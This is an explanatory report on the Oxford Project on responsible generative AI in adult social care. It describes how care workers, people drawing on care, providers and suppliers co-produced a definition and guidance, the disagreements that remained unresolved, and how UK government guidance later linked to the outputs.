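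They also saw themselves as people AI might be used on. They thought care workers should know if a device such as Alexa was recording them, just as people drawing on care should know if AI was being used in their care. They also pointed out that removing a name may not hide the identity of someone with a rare condition.

The care workers hoped AI would take over some administration and scheduling, and their statement expresses confidence that it cannot replace them. But Green told Birdie she had been surprised by how worried people were about losing their jobs, given the shortage of staff. She said she understood the worry better by March 2026, after seeing some of AI's effects on staffing levels. Either the group settled on confident wording despite its worries, or some of the worry was lost in drafting.

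Care Workers' Charity (2024) planned to launch the statement during Professional Care Workers Week that September, with a session on the 16th about guidance for the sector.

### The working groups

The project also organised its other participants mainly by role. A steering group with members from across the care community set the direction, and volunteers led the working groups. According to the white paper from the Institute for Ethics in AI, each group explored what generative AI meant for its members' work and lives and chose what to produce. Emmer De Albuquerque Green wrote that the groups met three to five times and started with people's experiences of AI, leaving formal definitions until later.

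| Group | What it produced, according to the white paper |
|---|---|
| People with lived experience | Overall guidance, co-produced |
| Community | A statement |
| Care workers | A statement |
| Care providers | Guidance for care providers |
| Technology suppliers | A pledge |
| Principles | Foundation principles |
| Evaluation framework | An evaluation of AI governance in formal care, still unpublished in April 2025 |

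The white paper lists these seven groups in a table, although its text refers to five and it thanks five group leads. Participation figures vary more, from over 50 individuals and organisations in Care Talk's *A Call to Action on the responsible use of AI*, a trade magazine article about the project's results, to over 70 in the white paper and more than 100 representatives in Emmer De Albuquerque Green's 2026 article. Some of the difference may come from counting each organisation once in some figures and each person it sent in others.

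### How people drawing on care took part

Think Local Act Personal, a partnership that promotes personalised care, worked with people who draw on care and with unpaid carers. According to its slides for a July 2025 workshop, published as the Social Care Institute for Excellence's *Co-producing guidelines on data and AI* (2025), a small team planned the work together, and participants then attended three online workshops, with reading and a briefing beforehand.

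At the first workshop, people shared what they already knew, hoped and feared. Experts joined the second to explain their views, and participants then had time to decide what they thought. At the last workshop, participants refined their ideas and chose priorities. They had set out their own concerns before hearing from the experts, which mattered because, according to the slides, experts tend to dominate conversations about technical subjects and "speak a different language".

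The partnership published the results in February 2025 as *Better choice, more control?*. According to Think Local Act Personal's introductory page, *Principles and priorities for the responsible use of Generative AI in care* (2025), the report contains principles for policy and practice, practical problems to solve, and areas where government and regulators should act urgently. The report gave unpaid carers and people who draw on care a document of their own, whereas their part in the February 2024 meeting is hard to trace.

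The slides do not show how many people took part or how the partnership found them. Holding the workshops online would have helped people who could not travel but may have excluded those who cannot easily use a computer. Peter Zein, an "expert by experience" at Kent Council, raised a similar problem with AI itself at the project's 2025 summit, in remarks published by the Institute for Ethics in AI. He said AI "is okay if you can talk or use your fingers". He wanted manufacturers to remember people who can do neither, but added that he could not have addressed the summit without technology.

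### Agreeing a joint text

Three more online workshops brought the different groups together. The organisers briefed participants on each group's positions, encouraged them to discuss their differences and helped them look for compromises. The participants produced first drafts of the guidance and a call to action. These workshops were probably the work of what the white paper calls the overarching co-production group, which examined what every working group had written. Emmer De Albuquerque Green described its task as making sure the combined document faithfully reflected what people had said in their groups.

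More than 50 participants then met in person in Oxford to debate and settle the definition and guidance. According to the workshop slides, they worked partly in their own interest groups and partly together, and reached some new compromises, though the slides don't list what anyone gave up.

The accounts do not clearly separate this deliberation from the AI in Social Care Summit on 27 March 2025. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *AI in Social Care Summit* reports that 150 people attended the summit and agreed the definition there. But the summit also included several panel discussions and a video message from Stephen Kinnock, the care minister, and Care Talk reported that the organisers launched finished documents that day. Most likely, the smaller group settled the text and the summit attendees publicly endorsed it.

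The guidance describes good use of AI in "I" statements and "we" statements. People who draw on care or work in it can use the "I" statements to check whether others are using the technology responsibly. Care providers and technology companies can use the "we" statements to check their own conduct. The statements cover eleven areas, including training, privacy, bias and human contact. They describe what people should be able to expect, which may differ from the care they receive now.

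### The definition of responsible use

The collaboration defined responsible use as use that "supports and does not undermine, harm or unfairly breach fundamental values of care". It named dignity, equality, wellbeing, independence, human rights, and choice and control among those values. The definition covers AI used in care or related work, so it could apply to a system that plans staff rotas as well as a chatbot that drafts care plans.

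A tool must therefore do some good as well as avoid harm. The word "unfairly" allows for some breaches. A sensor that alerts staff when the 84-year-old resident goes into the garden reduces her privacy, but it might also let her walk there alone. Whether the loss of privacy is fair depends on whether she agreed to it and whether staff could have kept her safe less intrusively. The definition does not specify who decides and, like the Oxford Statement, does not rank the values.

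Green told Birdie about a harder case, which a care worker had reported to the project. A person who hears voices had begun talking to a voice-activated AI that was pretending to be an alien. The person's wellbeing seemed to improve, and the caregivers were excited. Green pointed out that nobody would allow a human to do the same to someone with that condition. She thought it was probably not best practice but wanted to hear from a clinician. Under the definition, wellbeing counts in favour of the tool, while dignity and the risk of harm count against it, so people who accept the definition could still disagree about the case.

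To reach the definition, the participants first discussed what good care is, without mentioning technology, and then asked how AI might support or threaten it. They chose this approach over starting from a problem such as staff shortages.

The starting point can change which tool a care home buys. A manager who starts from a shortage of night staff might choose sensors because they reduce the number of checks. If she starts from the values of care, she also has to ask whether residents want the sensors, whether they sleep better with them, and whether anyone will miss the company of the staff who used to check on them. She can still count the staff time saved, because the white paper allows for specific problems and outcomes within this wider view. But a home that cannot fill its night shifts may have no good alternative to the sensors, and the definition is little help to its manager in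 that situation.

In February 2026, Emmer De Albuquerque Green and colleagues argued for this approach in a Personal View in *The Lancet Healthy Longevity*, focusing on older people. The article brought the definition to a wider academic audience but did not test whether it improves care. Nor is it an independent assessment, because co-author Tyler Reinmund had led a working group for the project and co-authors Kate Hamblin and Samir Sinha had spoken at the summit.

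### Disagreements and the project's answers

Emmer De Albuquerque Green recorded several disagreements and worries that remained after the deliberation. Her account is the fullest, but it is an organiser's.

Some participants feared that co-production would be mere rhetoric, because organisations rarely follow its principles. In response, the project used the Social Care Institute for Excellence's co-production framework and a guide from the Care Workers' Charity. Experienced facilitators and civil society groups led the working groups. The workshops and the care workers' approval of their own statement are some evidence that the project put co-production into practice. These steps do not prevent a care home from later buying a chatbot without asking its residents.

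Technology suppliers acknowledged that it was difficult to be open under pressure to compete and release products quickly. Green wrote that the structure of the process gave care workers and people drawing on care equal standing and stopped commercial interests from dominating. The suppliers also wrote a pledge. The Digital Care Hub's *Oxford project on responsible use of AI in social care* sets out its headings, which include transparency, accountability, training and responsible use of data.

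Several suppliers had signed the pledge by the time of the summit, but signing was voluntary, and a company can adopt the language of care without changing its product. Green herself warned about this more than a year later in *Who gets to define care in the age of AI?* (Green, 2026), calling it "care-washing". She was writing about AI companies in general, not the signatories.

Participants also feared that care homes would use AI as a reason to cut staff, which would make care worse. The project replied that its definition starts from rights and the values of care rather than efficiency. This is the weakest of its answers, because a home that installs sensors and removes a night worker could defend the cut in those terms by arguing that residents now sleep undisturbed. Staff and families could use the definition to object, but it wouldn't give them the power to stop the cut.

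The worry came up again at the summit. Care England's *Wrap-Up of the Ethics in AI Summit at Oxford University*, by a policy officer who attended, mentions both concern about cost-cutting in the name of efficiency and audience questions that stressed the human nature of care.

Unpaid carers and people who draw on care doubted that AI would serve them rather than policy makers and providers, and some groups trusted neither policy makers nor providers. The project responded by publishing the disagreements, which was more honest than claiming full agreement but gives people no new reason to trust a provider. Emmer De Albuquerque Green listed this mistrust among the unresolved tensions, along with how care services would pay for AI.

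Agreement on the definition also left open how much personal data people should share, since both sides could say they were defending the values of care. At the summit, Hamblin argued that bias and a lack of openness about how AI uses data make it hard for people to give meaningful consent. John Boyle, who had led a working group and co-written the white paper, thought people should share their data because personalised care needs it and the benefits outweigh the risks.

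Outside comment on the project has been favourable but limited. Stephanie Griffith of Social Care Wales, which supports the Welsh care workforce, attended the summit as a guest and wrote in *AI in social care* (Griffith, 2025) that she was struck by how firmly the work was grounded in the values of social care. The Nuffield Trust, an independent health think tank, calls the pledge on responsible AI "a step in the right direction" in *Clear the fog*, but argues that safe and effective use across the sector needs more action. Most care providers are small and lack back-office staff, and many care workers are likely to doubt their digital skills. The trust was judging the pledge and the state of the sector, not whether people drawing on care had been equal partners.

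### What the project delivered

The Oxford group had promised a framework by autumn 2024. The care workers' statement was ready that September, but the joint guidance did not appear until March 2025. The organisers did not explain the delay in the white paper that followed in April. Green later described co-production as time-consuming and expensive, and six months looks unrealistic for the sequence of workshops.

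The group made uneven progress on its other aims. It produced practical guidelines, and the white paper contains a short list of existing uses, though this falls well short of a roadmap. The outputs listed in the white paper do not include a training plan for the whole sector or a collection of lessons from around the world, although the summit included a panel on international experience.

The regulator took longer to provide clarity. The CQC's *Artificial intelligence in health and social care*, last updated in May 2026, encourages AI that benefits people and makes services more effective and efficient. It sets out only high-level principles of good use for providers. Two months before that update, Green told Birdie that guidance from the CQC and the government was needed more urgently than ever.

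In December 2025, the Institute for Ethics in AI brought leaders from the care community to Balliol College, Oxford, to review the guidance and plan a second summit for 26 March 2026. The organisers had announced an alliance on responsible AI at the first summit, and in July 2026 the institute reported that the project had led to the AI Alliance in Care. The alliance is meant to be a community for sharing good practice, and Green wrote that month that it was producing recommendations on AI governance for technology companies and care providers.

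### Official use of the guidance

On 23 October 2026, the Institute for Ethics in AI announced that the project's outputs were "part of the official government guidance for social care". The closest match is the page for care providers that the Department of Health and Social Care published on 29 September. In its summary, the department credits the Oxford Project with bringing organisations together to discuss the ethics of AI, says they co-produced guidance, and links to it. It does not separately mention the suppliers' pledge or the care workers' statement there.

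The link is official recognition and may bring the guidance to many more care providers, but it does not make the "I" and "we" statements government rules. The phrase "part of" suggests more than the link alone supports. The department presents its page as an introduction and best practice for providers.

The department's text also has a separate origin. Dementia Community's *Updated guidance and resources published* says the page updates guidance from an earlier website, Digitising Social Care. When that guidance first came out in July 2025, the Homecare Association's *New guidance on AI in care delivery* (2025) told members that the guidance brought together findings from three meetings of care providers. The notice does not mention people drawing on care, unpaid carers or care workers at those meetings. It referred readers to the Digital Care Hub for details of how the guidance was developed,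 so the hub's involvement may explain how the Oxford Project came to be included.

The November 2026 guidance from the Department for Education and the Department of Health and Social Care is aimed mainly at local authorities, although its principles also apply to other social care providers. It came out after the institute's announcement, so the institute cannot have relied on it. The Department of Health and Social Care's press release for the guidance began with the time AI could save on paperwork, which care minister Alison McGovern said would put the focus back on caring. Like the Oxford Project, she wanted more time for people, but she started from paperwork, the kind of problem the project had chosen not to start from.

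Providers were still asking for help that autumn. Dementia Community's *Report documenting care leaders' experiences of using AI published* describes the report on the survey of 26 care leaders. That report includes first ideas for a roadmap to help providers use AI. The Department of Health and Social Care was also funding work to identify new uses and risks and to inform future guidance. *Emerging AI issues and trends in adult social care* (Lacey, 2026) drew on interviews and a group discussion held for that work in July and August with technology suppliers, local authorities and "sector partners". That term could include groups representing care workers or people who draw on care, but the summary mentions neither.
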